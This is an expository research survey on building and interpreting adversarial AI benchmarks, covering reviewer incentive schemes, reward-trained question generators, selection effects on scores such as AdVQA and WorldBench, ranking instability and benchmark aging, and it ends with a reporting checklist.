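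Santy and colleagues accept that small, well-chosen payments can help people get started, and that people whose play creates value deserve fair compensation. The disagreement is about how much to rely on pay. Researchers could test this directly by recruiting hobby question writers, promising half of them a bonus, and comparing how sound the two groups' questions are and how many writers in each group come back.

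### Paying reviewers to compete

A careless reviewer can let a faulty question through whatever the writer's motives. In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore changed the incentives for reviewers. Their benchmark, KINA, has 899 text-only multiple-choice questions in 261 fields. Reviewers saw a question only if at least three of five leading models had answered it wrongly.

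A reviewer who is paid a flat fee per question earns the same for a glance as for a careful review. Approving a doubtful question is quick and carries no penalty. Jin and colleagues call the result "lazy consensus" and blame it for errors in HLE, although they don't separate its effect from that of the short time HLE's reviewers had.

In KINA, two reviewers assessed each question independently, without knowing who the other was. Both received base pay, and the one with the higher score also received a bonus if that score reached a set minimum. The minimum should stop two reviewers from agreeing to do careless work and share the bonuses, because careless work would often score below it. The organizers also audited 5% to 10% of approved questions at random and penalized both reviewers if they found a flaw.

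Jin and colleagues work out how large the bonus has to be. Suppose a careful review costs the reviewer Δ*C* more in time and effort than a careless one, and raises the chance of winning by Δ*p*. With a bonus of *B*, being careful brings in an extra *B* × Δ*p* on average. It pays if that is more than Δ*C*. Since Δ*p* depends on whether the other reviewer is careful, the organizer uses the smaller of the two possible values:

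*B* > Δ*C* / Δ*p*<sub>min</sub>.

Here are made-up chances of winning the bonus. The two reviewers' chances add up to less than 100% because sometimes neither qualifies.

| | The other reviewer is careless | The other reviewer is careful |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning with a careless review | 45% | 24% |
| Chance of winning with a careful review | 72% | 49% |
| Gain from being careful | 27 points | 25 points |

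Being careful raises a reviewer's chance of winning the bonus by at least 0.25. If a careful review takes an extra $4 worth of effort, the bonus has to exceed $4 / 0.25 = $16 to make that effort worthwhile. With a $20 bonus, a careful reviewer earns at least $5 more on average, so being careful is worthwhile even against a careful rival.

The organizer pays at most one bonus per question, so a little over $16 buys careful work from two people whose combined extra effort is worth $8. The organizer pays the difference because they can't see who is working hard, and its size depends on how accurately they can score the reviews. If scoring is so noisy that being careful raises the chance of winning by only 5 percentage points, the bonus has to exceed $80. If being careful doesn't raise the chance at all, no bonus is large enough to motivate careful work.

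Organizers who already exclude bad reviewers may need a smaller bonus than the basic formula gives, because careless reviewers risk losing future work. If carelessness costs a reviewer an average of $2 per question in lost future earnings, the bonus only has to cover the other $2 of effort, and the threshold falls from $16 to $8.

The proof is sound for the simple situation it describes. It compares the bonus with a flat fee under which reviewers have no other financial reason to be careful, and it doesn't rule out collusion among people who review together repeatedly.

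The description of how KINA applied the rule is also incomplete. In the theory, the organizer scores the quality of each review. In the process described, the score is a sum of ratings for the question on criteria such as factual accuracy and logic. Read literally, the bonus would go to whichever reviewer rated the question more highly, which would reward generous ratings instead of careful reviewing. Jin and colleagues call the score "validated", so somebody presumably checked it, but they don't explain how.

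They compared the new system with an earlier phase of the project, when reviewers got a flat fee:

| | Flat fee | Bonus and audits |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that reviewers revised or rejected | 41% | 58% |
| Flaws that one reviewer found and the other missed | 49% | 32% |
| Approved questions that later failed an audit | 8.7% | 3.4% |

All three changes are in the direction the theory predicts. But as Jin and colleagues stress, this is a before-and-after comparison. The flat-fee phase covered roughly the first 1,000 submissions, when the writers and reviewers were new to the job. The bonus and the audits also began at the same time, so either one could account for the improvement. Jin and colleagues also report an audit failure rate for the flat-fee phase, which they say had no audits, and they don't explain where that rate comes from.

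The first row needs particular care. Jin and colleagues call it the rate of caught flaws, but it counts every question that reviewers sent back, including any sound ones. The audit figures suggest that reviewers sent back some questions for other reasons than the flaws they had previously missed. Under the flat fee, 59% of questions passed and 8.7% of those failed an audit, so the reviewers had missed flaws in about 5% of all submissions. Yet the share that reviewers sent back rose by 17 percentage points. Either the later submissions were worse, or the reviewers became stricter with sound questions too, or the audits overlooked many flaws. (The calculation treats the revised questions as separate from the approved ones, which may not be quite right.)

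A randomized version would be easy to run. The organizer could randomly assign each question either to two reviewers paid a flat fee or to two who compete for a bonus, and audit both groups at the same rate. The same design would work just as well for image questions.

### When software writes the questions

Training software to write questions is another way to see what a reward encourages. Unlike people, the software isn't affected by professional pride or boredom, so it shows what happens when a question writer pursues only the reward. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to how often people would do this.

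Liu, Xiang and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Visual Question Answering*, trained a program to write questions that would draw a chosen answer from a VQA model. For a photograph of an airplane and the answer "yes", it might ask whether the landing gear is down. The program's reward was the product of three numbers:

- The VQA model's confidence in the chosen answer.
- A 1 if the question was new, or if it was the likeliest of several identical copies. The other copies got 0.
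- A 1 if a separate language model accepted the question as well-formed, and otherwise 0.

The three rewards are multiplied, so a repeated or garbled question scores zero, however confident the VQA model is. Liu and colleagues write that using the first reward alone would produce meaningless sentences. But none of the three rewards measures whether the question makes sense for the picture.

People then examined 500 of the resulting questions for each of four VQA models. Between 15% and 18% were irrelevant or assumed something false about the image. The questions about the airplane included "are the trees parked?", to which one model confidently answered yes. Another 20% to 33% were relevant questions that exposed real mistakes by the model. Roughly four in ten of the apparent mistakes therefore came from bad questions. The reward may not have caused all of the bad questions, because Liu and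 colleagues also included questions from a version of the program trained only to imitate human questions.

In *FuzzingRL*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2026) penalized unanswerable questions. They had a small vision-language model write questions about COCO photographs and a larger one answer them. A judge gave each question 1 point if the answer was wrong, 0 if it was right and −1 if the image didn't contain the answer. For each photograph and topic, the small model wrote several questions and learned to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest.

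After four rounds of training, the larger model's accuracy on the questions had fallen from 86.6% to 65.5%. People judged 7.75% of the final questions unanswerable, whereas all of the small writer's questions were unanswerable before training. Without this training, GPT-4o wrote 4.5% unanswerable questions, and a much larger model from the small writer's family wrote 9.3%. So the small writer got much better at causing mistakes while writing few unanswerable questions. Xu and colleagues don't report a version without the −1 penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed.

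The judge was usually GPT-4o, which assessed each answer five times, and people judged the answers when its assessment was uncertain. Even its confident judgments matched people's only 88% of the time. The 12% disagreement is almost as large as the 13% of questions that the larger model got wrong at the start, so some of the early rewards probably went to questions that hadn't really fooled the model. Penalizing unanswerable questions doesn't solve this problem, just as giving people an "unanswerable" box to tick doesn't catch a human writer's counting mistake.

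After about the fourth round of training, the questions kept getting harder for the model that the program was attacking, but their effect on three other models stopped growing and sometimes shrank. Human writers can overfit to one model in the same way, as the retrained copy of AdVQA's model showed. The finished program was less effective against other models than against its training target. GPT-4o answered 83.9% of the program's questions correctly, so the 34.5% fooling rate that Xu and colleagues list for GPT-4o elsewhere probably belongs to the training target.

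Xu and colleagues had a lower share of bad questions than Liu and colleagues, but the two projects were separated by eight years of progress in language models and defined a bad question differently. Together they support the modest conclusion that a check for well-formed sentences doesn't keep questions relevant to the picture, and that a program can learn to cause more errors even when its reward penalizes unanswerable questions.

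### The comparisons side by side

Only the last two projects in the table involve questions about images, and in both of them software did the writing.

| Study | What varied | Questions about images? | Random assignment? | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaushik and colleagues | Live model and bonus together | No | Yes | Better training for other adversarial datasets, worse for most others |
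| *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* | Explanations, feedback and qualification | No | Yes | Human-model gap doubled with expert judgments; no benefit from crowd judgments or from explanations alone |
| Bartolo and colleagues | Live model and bonus together; writing assistants | No | Yes | More validated successes; effect on the faulty share unknown |
| Jo and Raghavan | Originality or technical quality, with different competition rules | No, stories and product pitches | Yes | More variety with an AI assistant, slightly lower technical quality |
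| Mason and Watts | Amount of pay; payment rule | No, photo sorting and word puzzles | Yes | None from higher pay; better work when paid per completed puzzle |
| Ho and colleagues | Bonus for good work | No, other crowd tasks | Yes | Better only where effort could improve the result |
| Mekler and colleagues | Points, levels or a leaderboard | No, tags for paintings | Yes | More tags, but not measurably better ones |
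| Jin and colleagues | Reviewers' bonus and audits together | No | No, before and after | More questions sent back, fewer later audit failures |
| Liu and colleagues | Nothing; one reward with no check against the image | Yes, written by software | No | 15% to 18% of questions irrelevant or based on a false premise |
| Xu and colleagues | Amount of training on a reward that penalized unanswerable questions | Yes, written by software | No, before and after | More model errors; 7.75% of final questions unanswerable |

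## What a score on such a benchmark tells you

On an ordinary benchmark, a score estimates how often a model gets a certain kind of question right. When organizers keep only the questions that one model missed, another model's score also depends on how similar its mistakes are to the first model's.

### Three scores on AdVQA

Sheng and colleagues compared the model in the loop with its retrained copy and with people.

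| | VQA v2 | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | 73.56% | 10.33% |
| Same architecture, trained again | 71.36% | 26.64% |
| People | 80.78% | 91.18% |

The retrained copy is slightly worse than the original on ordinary questions but 16 points better on AdVQA. Selection alone can produce this pattern. Suppose two copies of a model each answer 1,000 questions. Both miss the same 300 because of a shared weakness, and each also misses 100 of the other 700 by chance. If the organizers keep only the 400 questions that the first copy missed, that copy scores 0%. The second copy gets about 86 of them right and scores 21%, although the two are equally good.

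People score 81 points higher than the model in the loop and 65 points higher than a retrained copy of it. If selection explains the whole 16-point difference between the copies, chance errors by the copy in the loop account for about a fifth of the 81-point gap.

Sheng and colleagues offer another explanation. They used AdVQA's validation questions to pick the best version of each model they evaluated, but they couldn't do that for the model in the loop because the questions didn't exist yet. This probably explains only a small part of the 16 points. When they trained two other models on the validation questions, those models' scores rose by only 4.4 and 5.5 points, and picking a version should help less than training.

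The model in the loop still scored 10% on questions it had answered wrongly. The usual VQA scoring rule gives credit for any answer that at least a few of the ten people gave, so a model can earn points when people disagree. Nearly all of the 10% comes from questions without a unanimous answer, since the model was right only about 0.1% of the time when all ten people agreed.

The human score is an imperfect measure too. People agreed with one another more on AdVQA than on VQA v2, perhaps because writers had asked more specific questions or because the two projects collected answers differently. People could also answer "unanswerable", which wasn't in the models' vocabulary, so when most people chose it, they earned credit that no model could. This probably adds only a few points to the gap between human and model scores, but those points come from faulty questions rather than from people's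 better visual perception.

Selection can push models' scores below the level of guessing. Always answering "no" would earn 62% on AdVQA's yes/no questions, and BERT, which was not given the pictures, scored 68%. The four vision-language models with published results for these questions scored between 53% and 57%. This is probably because of how the questions were selected, not because having the pictures makes models worse at yes/no questions in general. With only two possible answers, keeping the questions one model got wrong means keeping those whose right answer is the opposite of that model's answer, and similar models will tend to get them wrong too.

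### Whether rankings survive

Many readers only want to know which model is best, but AdVQA and VQA v2 rank models very differently. Among the eleven vision-language models that Sheng and colleagues trained on VQA v2 and tested on both, leaving out the one that question writers tried to fool, the rank correlation is about −0.5. (It would be 1 if the order were the same and −1 if it were reversed.) From VQA v2 to AdVQA, UNITER-Large drops from first place to sixth, and M4C rises from eighth to first, with a score of 33.5%.

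M4C's rise makes sense because it can read text in pictures, which many AdVQA questions require. The order of the other ten models is harder to interpret, partly because they all scored between 25% and 29%. The models that did best on VQA v2 may share the most mistakes with the model in the loop, which had won a contest on that dataset, but nobody has tested this. With only eleven models, a correlation of −0.5 could also be due to chance.

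The best-controlled evidence comes from text-only tests. Phang and colleagues used each of 18 models in turn to filter existing test sets with AFLite, then tested all 18 on every filtered version. Because the original questions stayed the same, any change in the models' ranking had to come from the filter.

On MNLI, a natural language inference dataset with three possible labels, guessing would score about 33%. Most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the researchers filtered the dataset with the strongest model. Average agreement among the human labelers fell from 88.5% to 73.2%. The models' ranking changed with the choice of filter, and the strongest filters distorted it badly on MNLI and SNLI. On two multiple-choice datasets, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order kept changing.

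Filtering with a model also hurt that model more than the others. Every model dropped several places in the ranking on the version filtered with its own pretrained base, except the weakest models, which were already at the bottom and did not move up.

Phang and colleagues acknowledge that some instability is unavoidable. If a filter leaves mostly questions on which every model scores close to chance, small differences decide the ranking. This explains the instability but doesn't help a reader choose a model.

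The researchers had less evidence on questions that people wrote to fool a live model. On the second and third rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, most models scored about at chance, but RoBERTa-Large, the type of model the writers had tried to fool, scored well below chance. On the *Beat the AI* questions, all models did worse, but stronger models still tended to do better. The researchers had only a few such datasets and declined to draw a strong conclusion from them.

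A newer text-only result suggests that the problem persists. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) filtered legal multiple-choice questions until Haiku 4.5 got only 20.4% right when shown just the answer choices. GPT-5.6, which wasn't used in the filtering, got 51.5% of the same questions right under the same conditions. The filter had removed the clues that Haiku 4.5 could use, but many remained that a better model could use.

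*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), also a text-only study, is a counterexample. It varied how strongly a question had to provoke biased answers to be kept, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. But Phang and colleagues changed which model selected the questions, and a ranking could easily survive one of these changes and not the other.

### Are the models that helped build WorldBench at a disadvantage?

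Yin and colleagues mark the four models in their results that also served in the loop. Out of fifteen, these came first, eighth, tenth and twelfth:

| Model in the loop | WorldBench score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.0% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4-Thinking, low effort | 53.0% | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-Plus-Instruct | 48.7% | 12 |

There is no sign of a collapse like the one on AdVQA, and the rules make one unlikely. Suppose each of the four models would answer 80% of a writer's draft questions correctly, independently of the others. If the writer keeps only the questions that at least one of them misses, each model will score 66% on those. An equally good model from outside the group would still score 80% if its mistakes were unrelated to theirs. But only 542 of the 2,000 questions were tested on these four models, so scoring 14 points lower on those would lower their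 overall scores by about 4 points.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first despite a handicap of that size, but such a handicap could easily reorder the middle of the table. Five models, including two from the loop, scored between 52.5% and 53.7%. Those scores are too close to show that Claude Opus 4.7 (53.7%) has better vision than GPT-5.4-Thinking at low effort (53.0%).

In two pairs of results, the version of a model that writers worked against scored lower, but it also did less reasoning, which could explain the gap by itself. The pairs are therefore not clear evidence that writing against a model lowers its score. GPT-5.4-Thinking scored 53.0% at low effort, the setting writers worked against, and 58.2% at high effort. Qwen3.5-VL-Plus scored 48.7% in the Instruct version, which writers worked against, and 59.3% in the Thinking version. Older models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families helped select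 the other questions, and their successors may have inherited some of their mistakes.

A fairer check would compare each marked model's score on the 542 questions it was used to select with its score on the rest. If a model did much worse on the 542 than similar models outside the group, selection would be the likely reason. The published scores are broken down by picture type, not by batch, so outsiders would have to run this comparison themselves.

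WorldBench's ranking does at least resemble those of ordinary benchmarks. For the models they ran on their own computers, Yin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.94 between accuracy on WorldBench and accuracy on three other image benchmarks. That is very high, though they present it as evidence that WorldBench measures something different, because it was the lowest average among the four. The correlation suggests that the selection didn't scramble the ranking, and that WorldBench adds little for someone who only wants a ranking. But the comparison covers just six models, none of them in the loop, and their WorldBench scores range from 34.6% to 56.6%, so they were easy to put in order.

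### The objection that failure is the wrong criterion

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting questions that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Bowman also co-wrote the filtering study by Phang and colleagues, so the main critique and the main evidence for it are not fully independent. Both papers deal only with text.

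Their first objection is about coverage. A reading comprehension benchmark should test everything that reading comprehension requires, including what models already do well. Keeping only the questions that a model gets wrong removes those that test skills it has mastered, so the benchmark won't detect whether a later model gets worse at one of them. For example, a set of image questions that consisted mostly of counting would be a poor test of whether a model can still recognize a dog.

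The second objection is that filtering can reward a model for being different instead of better. Here is a made-up example with 1,000 ordinary questions, of which the model in the loop misses 100:

| Model | Correct on all 1,000 | Correct on the 100 that the model in the loop missed |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | 90% | 0% |
| Model B, with unrelated mistakes | 80% | 80% |
| Model C, with fewer mistakes of the same kind | 94% | 40% |

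Model C is clearly the best, but Model B would lead on the filtered benchmark. Model B makes twice as many mistakes as the model in the loop, but most of them are on questions the filter removed. Bowman and Dahl worry that developers could exploit this, for example by avoiding the original model's training data so that their model makes different mistakes.

They recommend larger, better-checked benchmarks that cover the whole task, but these are expensive. A few thousand questions are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. They estimate that 500,000 text questions with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million at $15 an hour. Organizers who keep only questions that a model gets wrong avoid much of this expense, because they don't pay for thousands of questions that every good model gets right.

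Sheng and colleagues probably make the best case for the other side, though not as a direct reply. They concluded that AdVQA's questions mostly expose weaknesses of the whole field, because the other models also did poorly on them. VQA v2 had hidden those weaknesses. The retrained copy trailed people by 9 points on VQA v2 and by 65 on AdVQA. Even models trained on AdVQA's validation questions stayed at about 33%, so unfamiliarity with the style of the questions can't be the only problem.

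Shared failure is limited evidence, because every model also fails a question whose reference answer is wrong. But people matched AdVQA's reference answers 91% of the time, which they wouldn't have done if a large share of those answers had been wrong, even allowing for the questions they agreed were unanswerable.

The two positions are partly compatible because they apply to different uses of a benchmark. The results from Sheng and colleagues support using adversarial questions to find weaknesses. A developer who learns that a model can't count the drawings on a cat's tie has learned something useful, however the question was selected. The objections from Bowman and Dahl are strong when the benchmark is used to rank models, especially if one of those models was used to select the questions. A large lead over models that had no part in the selection is still some evidence that a model is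 better, as M4C's was, but a lead of a point or two isn't.

Neither side's case supports using these scores to estimate everyday error rates. The retrained copy got 71% of VQA v2 questions right and 27% of AdVQA questions. Someone who saw only the AdVQA score might wrongly conclude that the model fails nearly three times out of four in normal use. The VQA v2 score isn't a reliable estimate of everyday accuracy either, because the question writers were trying to stump a "smart robot".

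Bowman and Dahl suggest one way to compare models with adversarial questions. Organizers could hold a competition in which people try to fool several models, and measure how hard it is to find valid questions that fool each one. If writers needed an average of 5 tries against one model and 20 against another, the second would probably be better. For a fair comparison, the organizers would have to assign writers to models at random and give them the same pictures and pay. Each model would face questions written to fool it, so none would gain an advantage from being left out of the question-writing process.

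### How the scores age

A fixed adversarial benchmark starts to go out of date as soon as collection ends. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* tracks four text-only datasets from 2020 to 2024 using AdvScore, which is positive when skilled people do better than skilled models. The paper adds models in order of release, starting with one system from 2020.

The score for the questions from *Trick Me If You Can* was the highest in 2020 and then fell sharply, ending at 0.13. The scores for *Fool Me Twice* and Bamboogle have been negative since 2022. The score for AdvQA (Sung and colleagues) declined least and ended highest, at 0.31.

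That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because AdvQA's writers worked in the spring of 2023 and their questions were only about a year old in 2024. The scores for 2020 to 2022 show how older models would have done on questions that didn't exist yet. Bamboogle came out in 2022, when its score was already negative, so by this measure it was never adversarial after publication.

Recent sets can become outdated much faster. Within months, models solved nearly all the Leipzig mathematics questions that no model could solve at first.

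The only available results for WorldBench seem to be those in the paper. In June 2026, the project's page still listed the same fifteen models, led by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 64.0%. Yin and colleagues state in the heading above these results that WorldBench "remains far from saturated". This was true of those fifteen models, but it may not be true of models released since.

As a benchmark ages and models improve, faulty questions also account for a larger share of the remaining errors. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's questions have wrong reference answers, and every model fails on those. When the best model scores 64%, about one in seven of its apparent mistakes comes from a faulty question. When a later model scores 90%, half of them do. The ceiling for a model that answers correctly is 95%, and near that score most of the remaining failures come from the organizers' mistakes rather than the model's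 weaknesses. WorldBench's published results don't include a human score, which would give a rough idea of where its ceiling is.

### A hard test without selection by failure

The ActiveVision test suggests that a benchmark can be made difficult without filtering, so there may be less reason to accept filtering's drawbacks. For this test, described in *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) chose 17 tasks that people can't do at a glance, such as following a tangled rope to its end or counting the separate fields in an aerial photograph.

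For each task, a program draws a random arrangement of shapes and records the right answer, so nobody writes the questions one by one. An image model then redraws the picture to look like a photograph, turning loops into ropes or regions into fields. The researchers used five pictures per task, for 85 in total. They don't describe dropping questions that a model got right.

| | Score on ActiveVision |
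|---|---|
| Three people, average | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning effort | 10.6% |
| Claude Fable 5, highest reasoning effort | 3.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 as a coding agent | 50.6% |

The best model without tools scored about as low on Zhang and colleagues' tasks as AdVQA's model in the loop did on questions it had already got wrong. But selection can't explain the low score on Zhang and colleagues' tasks. They designed the tasks around an ability they suspected models lacked, then sampled questions at random, without removing those that a model happened to get right.

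This method also avoids the incentive problem, since there are no writers to claim false successes. The reference answers could still be wrong if the image model added a loop or erased a field while redrawing. However, the most accurate of the three human participants matched 83 of the 85 answers, so probably at most about two are faulty.

Eighty-five questions are more than enough to show a gap between 96% and 11%, but too few to rank the models. GPT-5.5 got nine right and Claude Fable 5 got three. With a test this small, GPT-5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 19% and Claude Fable 5's anywhere from 1% to 10%, so the ranges overlap.

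The agent results also show that scores depend heavily on the test conditions. Claude Fable 5 solved 43 questions (50.6%) when it could write and run its own image-processing code, compared with three (3.5%) when it couldn't. With code, it needed about 14 minutes and $7.63 per question, while people took about half a minute. Neither percentage is the model's "real" score, because each measures its performance under different conditions.

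Epoch AI's *SpatialViz-Bench* page describes a larger test of this type, with 1,180 computer-generated multiple-choice questions about mentally rotating, folding and slicing objects. People score about 82%, and the models with published results score much lower.

Generated tests such as ActiveVision have limits too. Its pictures are synthetic, and its 17 tasks cover only what its designers thought of, whereas a person questioning a live model can find a weakness that nobody suspected. It doesn't measure everyday error rates either, because few people ask a model to count tangled ropes. Its results do support half of Bowman and Dahl's claim, namely that a benchmark can be hard without selecting questions because models fail them. A sensible organizer might use writers to discover a weakness, then generate or sample new questions to measure how common it is.

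### What to look for in a report

Anyone who publishes a score on an adversarial benchmark should provide, or point to, the following information:

- The models in the loop, including their versions and settings, and how many questions each one faced. Their scores should be marked, as they are in WorldBench's results.
- The failure threshold, meaning how many models had to fail and on how many attempts.
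- Claimed and validated fooling rates, with a count of every try, including the failed ones.
- The pay rules, including any bonus, the evidence needed to earn it, and what happens when validators reject a claim. These show whether writers could have profited from faulty questions.
- An error audit by people outside the project, who check a random sample of the final questions and publish the number of faulty ones. If they find 20 in a sample of 200, the rate for the whole benchmark is probably between 7% and 15%.
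- Human scores on the same questions, from people who neither wrote nor validated them. If people can answer "unanswerable", models should be able to as well.
- Results on an unfiltered sample. In the first AdVQA collection, writers submitted about 47,000 questions that didn't end up in the dataset. Organizers could validate a few hundred questions drawn at random from everything submitted, including those the model got right, and report scores on them next to the main result. Those questions would still come from people trying to fool a model, so an estimate of everyday errors would need a second sample, drawn from what ordinary users ask.
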